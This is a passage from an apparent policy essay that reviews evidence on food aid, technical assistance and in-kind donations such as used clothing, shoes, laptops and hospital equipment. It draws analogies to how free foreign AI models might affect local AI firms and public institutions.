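Even where aid does lower the price, the farmers' loss is a gain for households that buy wheat. Levinsohn and McMillan combined two national surveys from 1999 and 2000, covering 16,520 urban and rural households in Ethiopia. At every income level, more households bought wheat than sold it, and net buyers were poorer than net sellers. Only 12 percent of rural households earned anything from wheat. The poorest households spent about 8 percent of their budgets on wheat, net of sales, compared with 1 or 2 percent for the richest, so a lower price helped the poor proportionately more.

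Levinsohn and McMillan classified roughly 85 percent of the poorest rural households as net buyers of wheat. Only about a fifth of these households reported buying any wheat, so the figure must either leave out the many who didn't trade wheat or count them as buyers. The paper also covers only the short run. Higher prices might have led farmers to invest and eventually made food cheaper, but the paper has no data over time to test this. In 2007 McMillan and a different co-author criticized the calculation of how much aid had lowered the price, because they found no apparent relationship between food aid and the prices farmers received.

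Food aid may still have harmed farming, but this evidence shows that a country can grow somewhat less wheat while most of its poor people gain. Similarly, the health ministry's patients might benefit from a free model that puts a local firm out of business.

### Where aid did harm

Barrett, who also co-wrote several of the studies discussed here, concludes in his survey that harm is most likely when aid arrives at the wrong time, goes to people who aren't short of food, or enters an isolated market. He also warns that the evidence is thin and often contradictory.

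Sorghum sent to Ethiopia in 2000 came late, as the next harvest was reaching the market. Some of it crossed into southern Somalia, where it contributed to a collapse in the price farmers received. In Mozambique, large deliveries of yellow maize lowered the price of white maize as well, and people invested less in growing and trading it. By contrast, when Liberian refugees in Sierra Leone sold part of their rations in the hungry season of 1990–91, the lower prices helped local families who were short of food.

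Donors cause some of the bad timing. Nunn and Qian (2016), in *The Determinants of Food-Aid Provisions to Africa and the Developing World*, studied shipments of cereal aid from 1971 to 2008. When a recipient's harvest fell by 10 percent, Italy's aid rose by about 2.6 percent and America's by a little over 1 percent. American aid also rose for two years after a good American harvest. Food was therefore more likely to arrive when the donor had plenty, which was not necessarily when the recipient was short.

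Food aid was hard to target even through food-for-work programs, which were supposed to select the needy automatically because only they would work for low pay. In rural Ethiopia, better-off households had more spare labor, so they took places that poorer households couldn't spare anyone to fill.

Researchers know least about how aid affected governments. Critics say aid let governments neglect roads, agricultural research and advice for farmers, but Abdulai and colleagues call this an open question. *Food Aid and Small-holder Agriculture in Ethiopia* argues that food aid was meant for droughts but became a permanent response to chronic hunger, and that farming would have developed differently if policy makers had changed course in the 1970s. That may be right, but the paper's evidence that aid is no solution is the decline in food production per person, which a run of bad harvests or bad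 policy could also explain.

### Buying the aid locally

A donor can also buy grain in the country and give it away there. If the donor in the example bought its 20,000 bags from the district's farmers, and the recipients ate all of it on top of their usual food, the price would rise to $12 and farmers would grow 110,000 bags. Farmers would gain, but poor families who received none of the aid would pay a fifth more for their grain.

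In practice the price effects seem to have been small. Arega and Shively cite a 2013 study of seven countries that found no significant link between local purchases of food aid and the level or volatility of prices. The study covered small, short pilot projects, so it can't show what would happen if a donor bought a tenth of the harvest. Barrett had often heard that traders hold grain back when they expect a donor to buy, but he found no careful documentation of it.

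Donors rarely bought much food aid locally. In 1999 they bought 30,000 tons of wheat aid inside Ethiopia and shipped in 22 times as much, mostly because they preferred to buy from their own farmers. Abdulai and colleagues see a case for accepting this, because governments may give more in total when the aid also pleases their farm lobbies. So even wasteful aid can deliver more than a smaller gift of cash. Similarly, a company that donates usage credits for its own AI model might never have given the money to a local developer.

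Shipped aid can also pay for local production. In Operation Flood, which began in India in 1970, the European Community donated milk powder and butter oil, and the program sold them inside India to finance dairy cooperatives. By 1985 the program had linked 43,000 village cooperatives, with 4.25 million milk producers, to more than 290 city markets. This gave farmers a buyer for their milk and a larger share of the retail profit. The donated milk powder could easily have undercut them, but it didn't compete with their milk in the long run because the program used the proceeds to connect them to the same customers.

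### Haiti's rice

Critics of food aid often cite Haiti, where imported American rice displaced much of the local crop, but donated rice was only part of the cause. In 1995, under pressure from the United States and international lenders, Haiti cut its import tariff on rice from 35 percent to 3 percent. American rice growers, subsidized by their government, then sold rice there commercially. Bill Clinton, who was president at the time, told a Senate committee in 2010 that the policy had been good for some farmers in his home state of Arkansas but had been a mistake.

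Haiti is better evidence about cheap commercial imports than about food aid, because the tariff cut alone could have done a lot of damage. Rice that landed at $300 a ton would have cost $405 after the old tariff and $309 after the new one, a 24 percent drop. Haitian farmers had also just come through a trade embargo and years of political violence. To blame aid for the decline, a researcher would need to estimate how much they would have grown after the tariff cut without the aid.

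### Food aid and civil war

Nunn and Qian also used the link between American harvests and American aid to test whether food aid prolongs civil wars, for instance because armed groups steal it. Simply comparing countries that receive more and less aid can't settle this, since donors may favor countries at war or avoid them. But the weather in Kansas is unrelated to wars in Africa, so if regular recipients of American wheat have more conflict after good American harvests and occasional recipients don't, the wheat is presumably the cause. Their 2014 study covered 125 countries over 36 years and counted a country as in conflict in any year with more than 25 battle deaths. They estimated that an extra 1,000 tons of wheat raised the chance of conflict by 0.3 percentage points.

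Christian and Barrett (2017), in *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict*, found a flaw in the method. American wheat production rose and then fell over those decades, and so did conflict, much more markedly among regular recipients of aid. The method counts anything that widens the gap in conflict between regular and occasional recipients in years of high production as an effect of wheat, even if it has nothing to do with food.

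Christian and Barrett ran several checks on the finding that food aid causes conflict. Big US wheat harvests led to more aid because the government had to buy wheat to support its price. Congress loosened that policy from 1985 and ended the obligation in 1996, so the estimated effect should have faded after 1996, but it was about as strong as before 1985. Christian and Barrett also shuffled the aid at random among countries within each year, and the method still almost always gave the result that aid caused conflict. It could even give this result on simulated data in which they had made aid prevent conflict. Other economists had earlier rerun the study with a more flexible statistical technique and declared the result robust, but they had kept the same comparison.

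The criticism doesn't show that food aid is harmless in wars. Koppenberg, Mishra and Hirsch (2023) reviewed the research in *Food Aid and Violent Conflict* and found that no study had a convincing way to isolate food aid's effect on conflict. That includes a 2020 study that found aid reduces conflict.

Research on AI could easily go wrong in the same way. A researcher might compare countries that use a lot of American AI with countries that use little, over years in which American companies cut their prices. If investors lost interest in start-ups everywhere during those years, but fastest in the countries most open to American products, the researcher would wrongly conclude that cheap AI had put local firms out of business. Repeating the analysis, however carefully, would give the same result. Shuffling the price cuts among countries, as Christian and Barrett did with wheat, would expose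 the problem.

### From grain to software

Of the lessons from food aid, the one about targeting applies best to AI. A free model for rural nurses who have no such tool displaces very little, while one offered to private hospitals in the capital may take a local firm's best customers. Food donors could at least try to choose who received the grain. A company that lets anyone sign up for a free chatbot makes no such choice, and the first people to sign up may well be those who would have paid for a local product.

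The 10 percent threshold doesn't apply to AI, even if it is right for Ethiopian grain. A donor has to pay for every bag, which keeps food aid to a modest share of what a country eats. An extra user costs an AI company so little that a free model could supply nearly the whole market. Ethiopian wheat is the closest thing to a test of aid on that scale, since wheat aid equaled the entire domestic crop in 2000 and 2003. The share of surveyed households growing wheat still rose from 24 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2009, though it might have risen further without the aid.

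Grain is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI developers to return to a market. Farmers plant it every year, so a family that gives up wheat for one season keeps its land and knowledge and can replant when the price recovers. A model developer shut out for a few years still has training costs to recover and has lost years of learning by doing. The mild effects found in Ethiopian farming are therefore weak evidence that subsidized foreign AI would do little harm to local software firms.

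The same difference can also help a country. A bag of wheat feeds a family once, but an open-weight model remains available after the donor leaves, and any number of local firms can build on it. AI used this way is more like the fertilizer that Kenyan farmers bought than the grain that paid for it.

Grain aid did the most harm in districts with poor roads, where farmers had the local market to themselves. Local AI firms, by contrast, compete with foreign models online with or without a subsidy. Small languages are an exception. If foreign models handle a language badly, a local speech tool has that market to itself, and a free foreign tool that suddenly worked well would be a far bigger shock to the local firm than to firms that already face foreign competition.

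Food aid seldom made families dependent, according to research Barrett cites, because it came in small amounts and at unpredictable times. Ethiopian farmers couldn't plan around it. By contrast, a free AI service is available every day until the supplier withdraws it, so clinics and ministries will probably plan around it.

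## Did technical assistance build local institutions or stand in for them?

Technical assistance means foreign experts, training and advice that donors pay for, such as an engineer who runs a city's water department while preparing a local successor. Donors spent $14.3 billion on it in 1999, according to *Capacity for Development* (2002), a book edited by Fukuda-Parr, Lopes and Malik for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Technical assistance resembles subsidized AI more closely than grain does, because it supplies a skill that the recipient could in principle acquire. It was also meant to become unnecessary, so it is fair to judge it by what remained after the experts left.

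### Berg's charge

Around 1990, UNDP and more than 30 African governments reviewed how technical assistance had worked. *Rethinking Technical Cooperation* (1993), by the economist Elliot Berg, drew on those reviews, most of which found that foreign experts got the job done but did much less to strengthen local institutions. The reviews also found the assistance expensive, driven by donors' wishes, and likely to deepen reliance on foreign experts.

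Technical assistance usually paired a resident foreign expert with a local official, the "counterpart," who was supposed to learn by working alongside the expert. Suppose a donor needs a budget report by June. The expert can write it in a week, while the counterpart would need two months and make mistakes, so the expert writes it. The same thing happens the next two years. Each decision is sensible and the ministry gets good reports, but after three years the counterpart has still never written one. A 1994 follow-up to Berg's book, summarized in UNDP's *Capacity Development* (1997), concluded that resident experts seemed to discourage learning by doing in this way. The gap in pay between the expert and the counterpart also bred resentment.

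In 1989, technical assistance to sub-Saharan Africa, excluding Nigeria, equaled 14 percent of government revenues. In ten countries it equaled at least 30 percent.

Berg's charge, like the rest of this literature, relies on reviews that recorded how assistance had gone but didn't compare ministries that had experts with similar ministries that had none. Many African civil services were in crisis in those years, with falling pay and shrinking budgets, and UNDP blamed much of the poor record on that. A ministry that was losing its best people would have ended up weak with or without a foreign adviser. UNDP also noted that governments often asked for experts to get work done, not to learn how to do it, so a government that wanted a dam and got one may not have considered the project a failure.

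### What donors changed

Donors had started to respond before Berg's book came out. In 1991 the Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments, published principles that called for changes in practice, and in 1994 it held a conference on the subject with UNDP and the World Bank. Donors sent fewer resident teachers and engineers and relied more on local professionals. UNDP moved toward letting governments run its projects.

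By the agencies' own ratings, projects got better. The share that the World Bank rated satisfactory rose from 72 percent in the early 1990s to 81 percent by the end of the decade. But these ratings are mostly based on whether a project met its own objectives, so a project that set out to train 200 tax inspectors and trained them will score well even if the tax office works no better afterwards. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues found that donors had not carried out many of the recommendations from 1991 and 1993, and that critics still accused technical assistance of displacing local alternatives. They worked for UNDP, which provides technical assistance, so their criticism is more credible, but their conclusion that poor countries needed more technical assistance, in a better form, deserves a little more suspicion.

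They attributed the lack of change to each party's incentives. Donors answer to taxpayers who want visible results and worry about theft, and an expert inside the ministry also lets the donor monitor it. Consultants who criticize the system don't get hired again. Finance ministries are reluctant to turn down foreign exchange. Birdsall (2004), in *Seven Deadly Sins*, counted impatience with institution building among donors' worst failings. In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors and recipients endorsed working through recipients' own systems, but Terry (2026), in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, reports that the follow-through faded. About 78 percent of Uganda's public-sector aid still comes as separate projects.

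### An experiment in Ugandan villages

The best evidence on what foreign help does to a public service also comes from Uganda. The government had created a scheme of volunteer village health workers, who visit pregnant women and young children at home, hand out basic medicines and refer patients to clinics. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) covers 127 villages in a region the scheme reached around mid-2009. The government wanted two volunteers per village, but a year later 73 of these villages had one and the other 54 had none.

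In June 2010 a large foreign charity launched a nearly identical service in 66 of the 127 villages. Researchers had picked the 66 at random within each of twelve areas, and the charity stayed out of the other 61 until the study was over, so those villages show what would have happened without it. Thirty-six of the 66 already had a government volunteer. The charity surveyed households with young children just before it arrived and again in December 2012.

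The charity found a worker in every village it entered, including those where the government had failed to find one. Its workers earned about $19 a month for 13 hours a week by selling soap, condoms and other household goods on commission during their rounds, while the government's volunteers earned nothing.

The charity added a service in villages where the government had no volunteer. In villages that already had one, it hired that same person about half the time. The number of government workers there fell by 0.47 per village, so the charity's arrival added only about half a worker to the total. The share of households receiving care from any health worker fell by 13.8 percentage points in these villages, a drop of about a quarter from its level with the volunteer alone.

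Deserranno and colleagues then separated the villages by whom the charity had hired. The table shows how each group differed from comparable villages that the charity did not enter.

| Before the charity came | Whom the charity hired | Households receiving care from any health worker | Households with an infant death | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government volunteer | A new worker | +33.4 points | −6.8 points | −83.7 |
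| One government volunteer | That volunteer | −23.7 points | +9.4 points | +63.6 |
| One government volunteer | Somebody else | +7.0 points | −4.7 points | −39.4 |

Only the top row is an experimental result. The charity entered villages chosen at random, but it did not choose whom to hire at random. It tended to hire the volunteer in smaller villages, which may have differed in other ways. The researchers adjusted for village size, wealth, access to clinics and earlier infant deaths, but they still call the split descriptive. The 7-point rise in the bottom row could also be due to chance.

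The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The estimates imply roughly 40 infant deaths per 1,000 births in villages with only a government volunteer. A further reduction of 39.4 deaths per 1,000 would leave almost none, when the national rate was 66.

A village whose volunteer changed employers still had a health worker, but the job had changed and the village's infants fared worse. In separate data on the same charity, workers spent 21 to 37 percent of their time on free health care, or about three to five hours a week, while government volunteers elsewhere in Uganda worked about ten hours a week. The charity may also have attracted the volunteers who cared most about money, since its applicants in another part of the country were 14 percentage points more likely to rank earnings as the most important feature of a job. Some of the harm therefore came from the commissions,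 and a charity that paid its workers for home visits might have done less harm.

Nobody replaced the volunteers who left. Local clinics were supposed to track volunteers and find successors, but most were too short of staff. The central government had no list of who worked where, so it couldn't have moved people to fill the gaps, and the charity couldn't have avoided villages that already had workers even if it had wanted to.

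The charity also seems to have affected schools. In villages without a government volunteer, the chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell by 5.2 percentage points, from about 89 percent, and fewer children attended. Deserranno and colleagues suspect that the charity gave part-time work to teachers, who were among the few other educated people in the village, but they had no data on teachers to check this. An evaluation of the health program alone would have found a large success in these villages and missed the school closures. Similarly, if foreign AI laboratories hire local engineers, the loss may fall on a tax office or a university rather than on any AI firm.

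The experiment ended after the second survey, when the charity moved into the remaining villages, so it could not show whether the charity's presence would in time have led more people to train as health workers. The published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), emphasizes that the charity took the government's worker where skilled people were scarce and added a second worker where they were more plentiful.

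### Allowances and many small donors

A donor can also draw officials away from their regular work without hiring them. In research that Terry summarizes, Maria Nagawa studied Uganda's central government, where officials earn extra allowances for working on donor projects. An additional $10,000 a year in allowances made officials 28 percentage points more likely to choose a project. Officials who got the project they preferred worked harder on it and spent less time on their regular duties. They also said they would rather work on government-funded programs, but they chose the departments with more donor money.

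*Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients* (Knack and Rahman 2004) offers an explanation for why donors hire staff away from ministries even though they know it does harm. It models a donor deciding whether to hire government administrators to run its projects. In a simplified version, suppose that hiring a ministry's best accountant is worth $50,000 to the donor's own project but costs all the donor-funded projects that rely on the ministry a total of $200,000. A donor that runs a tenth of those projects bears $20,000 of the loss and makes the hire, while one that runs 40 percent of them bears $80,000 and doesn't. Donors stop hiring once their share passes 25 percent. A small donor will also hold back if it cares enough about other donors' projects. If the donor with a tenth of the projects counts the others' $180,000 loss at half weight, it sees a total cost of $110,000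 and doesn't hire.

Knack and Rahman studied aid-receiving countries between 1982 and 2001. Bureaucratic quality, measured by an index, tended to decline where many donors each supplied a small share of the aid, and where less of the aid came from multilateral agencies such as the World Bank. Knack and Rahman used the multilateral share as a proxy for how much donors care about one another's projects.

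This fits the model, but so do other explanations. A country sliding into crisis may lose its one big donor and attract a dozen small emergency programs, in which case the failing bureaucracy caused the scatter of donors. The multilateral share is a loose measure of concern for others, since those agencies may prefer governments that already work well. One number for a whole civil service can't show whether administrators left for donor projects, which is the step the model tries to explain. The food-aid research showed how easily two trends across countries can look like cause and effect. The Ugandan studies are better evidence that donors pull people out of government, and Knack and Rahman offer a reason why well-meaning donors would keep doing it.

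By their logic, a single dominant AI supplier looks better on this one count. A company whose tools run across the whole health ministry loses something if the ministry's engineers leave, while a company with one pilot project does not. But the ministry also depends on that one company.

### When aid replaces the budget

Suppose a ministry spends $10 million a year on clinics. A donor then supplies northern clinics with $4 million worth of staff and medicine, and the ministry moves $3 million of its own clinic money from the north to roads. Total spending on clinics has risen by only $1 million. The country hasn't lost anything yet, because it has $3 million more in roads, which its government may have been right to want. But if the donor leaves, northern clinics lose $4 million of support, and the ministry has to find $3 million to get back to where it began.

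Even when a donor gives goods or experts instead of cash, the ministry can still move the money it would otherwise have spent on them. Deserranno and colleagues cite two working papers, one on Ghana and one on African countries that receive Chinese aid, which found that governments moved resources away from regions with aid projects and that outcomes there got worse. In rural Uganda, the government knew too little about its own staff to do this on purpose, so the loss came through the workers instead.

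Aid can also use up public money. Donors often expect host governments to contribute staff and funds to projects, and Fukuda-Parr and colleagues complain that donors pick the visible activities and leave governments to pay for the routine ones. Some public functions end up funded entirely by a donor, such as household surveys that stop when the donor's funding does.

### The look of a working institution

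Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments fail to carry out their own policies, describe another outcome, which they call isomorphic mimicry. They borrowed the idea from animals that protect themselves by looking like a more dangerous species. A public agency can copy the laws, organization chart and software of a respected foreign counterpart without being able to do what the counterpart does. If donors pay for the resemblance, the agency survives and has little reason to take on the harder job of improving its work.

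Donors' habits make this kind of imitation likely. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues describe a preference for things donors can point to, such as courses, manuals and computer systems. Paper records can also be very inaccurate. Deserranno and colleagues cite a 1998 report that found serious discrepancies in Uganda, Ghana and Zimbabwe between the staff on ministries' lists and the staff actually working. Uganda's village health scheme dates from 2001, but the government couldn't put it into practice in many rural areas for nearly a decade. That delay seems to come more from a shortage of money and people than from imitation. The idea is easy to over-apply, because almost any weak agency can be described as a mimic after the fact.

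The idea is more useful as a test beforehand. Before paying for a national AI institute's new building, a donor could ask the institute to find the errors in a medical chatbot. An institute that can do this in a borrowed office already has some capacity.

### Where it worked

Fukuda-Parr and colleagues count programs in several former communist countries of Eastern Europe among the most successful technical assistance of their time. These programs had many of the features that critics blamed for failure in Africa, including one-way advice, agendas set largely by donors, and conditions on funding. But the countries already had literate populations and highly developed public sectors, so an adviser on tax law could talk to people who had been running a tax office for years. Their governments also wanted roughly what the donors wanted.

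This is evidence about what helps assistance succeed. It is weaker evidence that assistance can create an institution, because governments that capable and keen on reform might have managed with much less advice.

India's dairy program, Operation Flood, is a better example of foreign support that left a working institution behind. Because the foreign contribution was mostly donated milk powder and butter oil, the program relied far less on resident experts than the African ones did. Its cooperatives copied an Indian model, a farmers' cooperative at Anand, in Gujarat, that had been collecting and selling milk since 1946. Indians ran the program, and the farmers belonged to the cooperatives that bought their milk. Most importantly, the cooperatives earned income from city customers that would continue when the donations stopped. A country without a similar cooperative to copy might not have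 got the same result from the same donations.

### Staff, employers and the year after the donor leaves

Foreign help can draw away a country's existing staff, but it also needs them to be useful. In 30 of the villages the charity in Uganda entered, it had no volunteer to poach, and it did the most good there, apart from the schools. In Eastern Europe, experienced officials made the advice useful. A health ministry with no software engineers therefore has little to lose from a foreign AI team and will probably learn little from it. A ministry with three has much more to gain or lose, so the terms of the deal matter most there.

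The first of those terms is who employs the staff. In villages with a volunteer, the result depended on whether the charity hired that person or somebody else. Outside money can have a similar effect even when officials stay on the public payroll, as the project allowances did. There is sometimes a good reason to accept the damage, because people who need a clinic this month can't wait for civil service reform. Blum and Rogger's *Public Service Reform in Post-Conflict Societies* describes donors who bypass public servants after a war to meet urgent needs, even though this sets back state-building.

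The evidence is thinnest on what happens when the donor stops paying. The Ugandan study ended while the charity was still there and expanding. UNDP warned that developing skills without adequate funding leaves trained people with no budget to do their jobs. The Indian cooperatives could count on income from milk sales, but a public institution usually depends on the treasury. If a foreign company pays two clinicians for three years to keep the health ministry's medical test questions up to date, their work will stop in year four unless the finance ministry has already agreed to pay them. The health ministry could ask for a grant that covers all of their salaries in the first year, two-thirds in the second and one-third in the third. If the treasury misses its share in the second year, the health ministry will learn that the arrangement won't last while it still has time to act.

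## What happened when technology and manufactured goods were donated?

Donated shoes and clothes are more like the health ministry's free model than foreign advisers are, because someone local may already be selling the same thing. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the sales lost to donated clothes and shoes. With laptops and hospital machines, they have mostly asked whether the gift worked at all.

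### Used clothes and African factories

Charities in rich countries can't sell most donated clothes at home, so they sell the surplus to exporters, who ship much of it to Africa for traders to sell in local markets. In 1995, used clothing filled about 16 percent of the containers that carried American exports to Africa. The price African shoppers pay covers the shipping but not the cotton or the sewing. A local factory has to recover those costs too, so it is in much the same position as an AI developer whose foreign rival has already paid for training.

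Frazer (2008), in *Used-Clothing Donations and Apparel Production in Africa*, attributes roughly 40 percent of the decline in African clothing production and 50 percent of the decline in clothing employment between 1981 and 2000 to imports of used clothing. African factories also faced recessions and competition from cheap new clothes in those years. A country in economic trouble may import more used clothing because its people have less money, in which case the imports are a symptom of that trouble.

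In an earlier draft, *The Impact of Used-Clothing Imports on Apparel Production in Africa*, Frazer explains how to tell whether used-clothing imports cause a decline in African clothing production or result from it. Frazer first predicted how much used clothing each African country would buy from each rich country in a given year, based on the two countries' populations and areas, the distance between them, whether either is landlocked, and the rich country's total used-clothing exports that year. None of these should depend on how African clothing factories are doing, since most people who gave away clothes had no idea where they would end up. Frazer then estimated the effect on clothing production using only the part of each country's imports that these predictions explained, while allowing for the country's lasting characteristics and total manufacturing output.

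By the draft's estimates, a 1 percent increase in used-clothing imports meant about 0.28 percent less clothing production. Used-clothing imports per person grew by an average of 11.5 percent a year, which implies that clothing production per person fell by about 3.2 percent a year. The estimated effect nearly doubles without Mauritius, the region's most successful clothing producer. This makes sense because factories that export depend less on customers at home.

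The method has a weakness similar to one Christian and Barrett found in research on food aid and war. Exports of used clothing grew strongly in the same decades that African clothing production shrank, and the equation in the draft doesn't control for the year. Controlling for total manufacturing removes shocks that hit all factories alike, but cheap new clothes from abroad would have hurt clothing factories in particular, and the method could attribute that damage to used clothes. The trade figures also miss any clothing smuggled between African countries. Used clothing probably did hurt African factories, but the 40 percent estimate is less certain than it looks.

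Nobody has shown whether African countries lost overall. Frazer thought shoppers clearly gained but couldn't estimate how much, because household surveys did not separate used from new clothing.

### One pair of shoes per child

A much smaller randomized trial avoids most of these problems. In *Do In-Kind Transfers Damage Local Markets?*, Wydick, Katz and Janet (2014) studied 979 households in 18 communities in rural El Salvador. TOMS Shoes, an American company that gave away a pair of shoes for every pair it sold, helped pay for the fieldwork, but the researchers registered their methods before analyzing any data. Children in nine randomly chosen communities received canvas shoes at the start, and children in the other nine received them after the study ended.

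Every household also received two discount coupons for a local shoe store, one for shoes costing up to $10 and one for shoes costing between $10 and $20. If the gift replaced purchases, households that received it should have used fewer coupons. They used slightly fewer, with 32.8 percent redeeming the cheaper coupon and 32.7 percent the more expensive one, compared with 33.6 percent and 35.0 percent of the other households. Households' own reports of what they bought suggest that shops lost about one sale for every 20 pairs given away.

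All 30 main estimates pointed to lost sales, but none was statistically significant, and they were not independent because they came from the same households. The trial was also too small to rule out serious harm. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only a drop of about 14 percentage points or more, or two-fifths of the sales made with the cheaper coupon. It lasted only three to four months, so it would have missed purchases that parents put off until after it ended.

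Nearly all the shops sold imported shoes, so any loss fell on shopkeepers and not on Salvadoran shoemakers. If the estimate of one lost sale for every 20 pairs donated is right, shops in a town that buys 2,000 pairs of children's shoes a year would lose 50 sales, or 2.5 percent of the total, after a donation of 1,000 pairs. Giving the same number every year could do more harm, as with regular food aid.

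*Shoeing the Children* (Wydick, Katz and colleagues, 2016) found that donated shoes had generally insignificant effects on children's health and slightly improved boys' school attendance. Only two of the 1,492 children aged 6 to 12 had owned no shoes beforehand. The children liked the donated shoes, and the most common answer was that they wore them every day. Children who received the shoes were also more likely to say that outsiders should provide for their families, but the researchers had no evidence that this attitude changed anyone's behavior.

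### Laptops in Peruvian schools

One Laptop per Child supplied cheap, sturdy laptops to schoolchildren in more than 40 countries. In Peru, where the government ran the program, researchers randomly chose 296 of 531 rural primary schools to receive laptops. By the end of 2009, nearly every pupil in those schools had one. After 15 months, these pupils were doing no better in school than pupils in the other 235 schools.

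*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect after ten years on test results, finishing primary or secondary school, or going to university. The long follow-up matters because teachers might need years to learn to use laptops well. According to the researchers' summary for VoxDev, *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the results rule out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. A gain of 0.05 would move an average pupil up about two places in a group of 100. The share of pupils who moved up to the next grade each year fell by about one percentage point.

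Surveys in 140 of the schools suggest why. Teachers in schools that received laptops were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, but they were no more skilled with computers and used them in class only slightly more. Pupils became much better at using the program's laptop but gained little skill with ordinary computers and none with the internet (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*). From 2014 the number of working laptops also began to fall, as some broke or went missing. By 2019 the comparison schools had about 0.4 laptops per pupil, but the results hold for the earlier years, when the gap was wider.

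The researchers measured pupils and teachers, so the trial provides no evidence about Peruvian computer sellers or software firms. *One Laptop per Child at Home* (Beuermann, Cueto and colleagues, 2015), a separate experiment, gave about 1,000 laptops to children in Lima, who then used computers outside the home somewhat less, which may have taken business from internet cafés. The rural trial has a clearer lesson for training, which is that a ministry's staff could become very good at using one company's chatbot without learning anything that would help them build, test or replace it.

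### Hospital machines and the people who repair them

Hospital inventories from sixteen countries, taken between 1986 and 2010 and listing 112,040 devices, show that about 40 percent of medical equipment in developing countries was out of service. No country's figure was higher than 47 percent. *The availability and functionality of medical equipment*, a more recent count at hospitals in Ethiopia's Amhara region, found that a quarter of 2,259 devices weren't working in June 2023. Health experts often describe a larger problem, saying that most medical equipment in poor countries is broken. In 2010 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 70 percent of the more complex devices didn't work when they reached their destination.

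These inventories don't separate gifts from purchases, so 40 percent is not the failure rate of donated machines. *Problems with systems of medical equipment provision* (Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin, 2018) compared the two, using 3,421 devices in 64 hospitals in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia. In the first year after arrival, donated equipment was more likely to be out of service than purchased and loaned equipment combined. At five to six years, purchased equipment was doing worse than donated equipment. The first result may arise because hospitals choose more carefully when they are buying. The second may arise because hospitals had already thrown out the worst donations, which a one-time survey would miss.

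Loaned machines were the most likely to work. A lender who wants the machine back, or who earns money from the supplies it uses, has a reason to keep it running. An AI model that runs on the supplier's servers is like a loaned machine. The supplier fixes it, so it will probably work, but the ministry's own staff may never learn to fix it. An open-weight model on the ministry's computers is closer to a donated machine, because someone local has to maintain it.

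Technicians in all three countries said the biggest obstacle to repair was getting spare parts, accessories and supplies. In the earlier inventories, at least half of the manuals were missing, and many technicians had no formal training. In *Equipment repaired is equipment gained*, Srinivasan (2009) describes finding a donated Japanese operating table beside a hospital's garbage pit, overgrown with weeds, and complains that donors often provide neither repairs nor training. Yet in one repair project covering about 3,000 broken devices, 66 percent could be put back into service using local materials costing less than $50.

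Repair technicians are therefore a form of local capacity, and foreign equipment can create work for them if somebody pays their salaries. *Effect of deploying biomedical equipment technician on the functionality of medical equipment* compared rural government hospitals in Nepal with and without a posted technician. Hospitals with one had fewer broken devices in every category. The researchers acknowledge that staff who wanted to keep the program had a motive to give favorable answers. A newborn care program in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania also supported hospital repair workshops. *Strengthening biomedical engineering systems in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that the typical workshop's score for staff, tools, parts and procedures rose from 28 percent in 2020–21 to 50 percent in 2023. That study had no comparison group, and the later survey included more hospitals.

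Donated hospital equipment could do little harm to local manufacturers because there were hardly any. Of 1,242 devices in ten Indonesian hospitals, 52 were made in Indonesia, and many of those were wheelchairs, lamps and tables.

### Paying for a net after getting one free

Health workers have long worried that people who get something free will refuse to pay for it later. Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, tested this in western Kenya with a new long-lasting insecticidal bed net, which protects against malarial mosquitoes. In the first phase, 1,120 households received vouchers for the net at randomly assigned prices from zero to $3.80. Among households offered the net at $3.80, 7 percent bought it. More than 60 percent bought it at $0.75, and 98 percent took it when it was free.

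A year later, households in four of the six areas were offered another net, all at $2.30. Those first offered a net for $0.75 or less were 7.2 percentage points more likely to buy than those first offered a higher price (roughly 22 percent compared with 15 percent). They had slept under the net and found it worth having. Dupas also fitted a model that separates this learning from anchoring, the tendency to judge a price by the last one paid, and found a large learning effect and no anchoring.

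In a trial in northern Uganda, giving away products people already knew reduced later purchases. According to J-PAL's *To Charge or Not to Charge*, sellers visited 3,884 households with a painkiller, a deworming drug or a little-known treatment for childhood diarrhea, and either gave the product away or offered it at the market price. About ten weeks later, a different company offered most of the households the same product for sale. Those that had received it free were 10 percentage points less likely to buy it than those first offered it at the market price. The drop came from the painkiller and the deworming drug, while purchases of the diarrhea treatment did not fall significantly. Some households may not have bought more because they still had tablets left.

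Free trials therefore seem to raise later demand when people underestimate a product and lower it when they already know its value. A free trial can also show people that a product isn't worth buying. When a Kenyan school program introduced a small fee for deworming, coverage fell from 75 percent to 19 percent, and Dupas suspects that the free years had taught parents that the treatment wasn't worth the cost to them.

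The effect of free AI on local firms depends partly on what users learn from it. Nurses who try a free model may learn that clinical software is useful, which would help any firm that sells it, including local ones. Or they may learn that this particular model is good, which would help only its owner. Dupas's study can't distinguish between these effects because both vouchers were for the same net. The manufacturer, Sumitomo Chemical, donated the nets for the study.

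No local shop sold that net. Dupas's team offered it to 23 retailers, and none would pay more than $1.50 wholesale because they feared nobody would buy it. In such a market, a subsidy can create customers whom a private seller could later serve. Shops did sell ordinary nets at a subsidized price of $1.50, and the experiment did not measure whether those sales fell.

### Why the clothing factories were more exposed

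African clothing factories had the worst combination of circumstances. They already existed, most of them sold domestically, and the competing goods arrived every year in growing amounts. A secondhand shirt also competes with new shirts for as long as someone wears it, and Frazer found that both each year's imports and the accumulated stock of used clothing reduced production.

A donated product that breaks takes fewer sales from local sellers, but it also does less good. Hospital machines that fail for lack of a $50 repair are mostly a waste, and the laptops in Peru were a waste even while they worked. Aid officials who want to avoid harming local producers could therefore make the mistake of judging donations only by lost local sales, which would make a useless donation look harmless.

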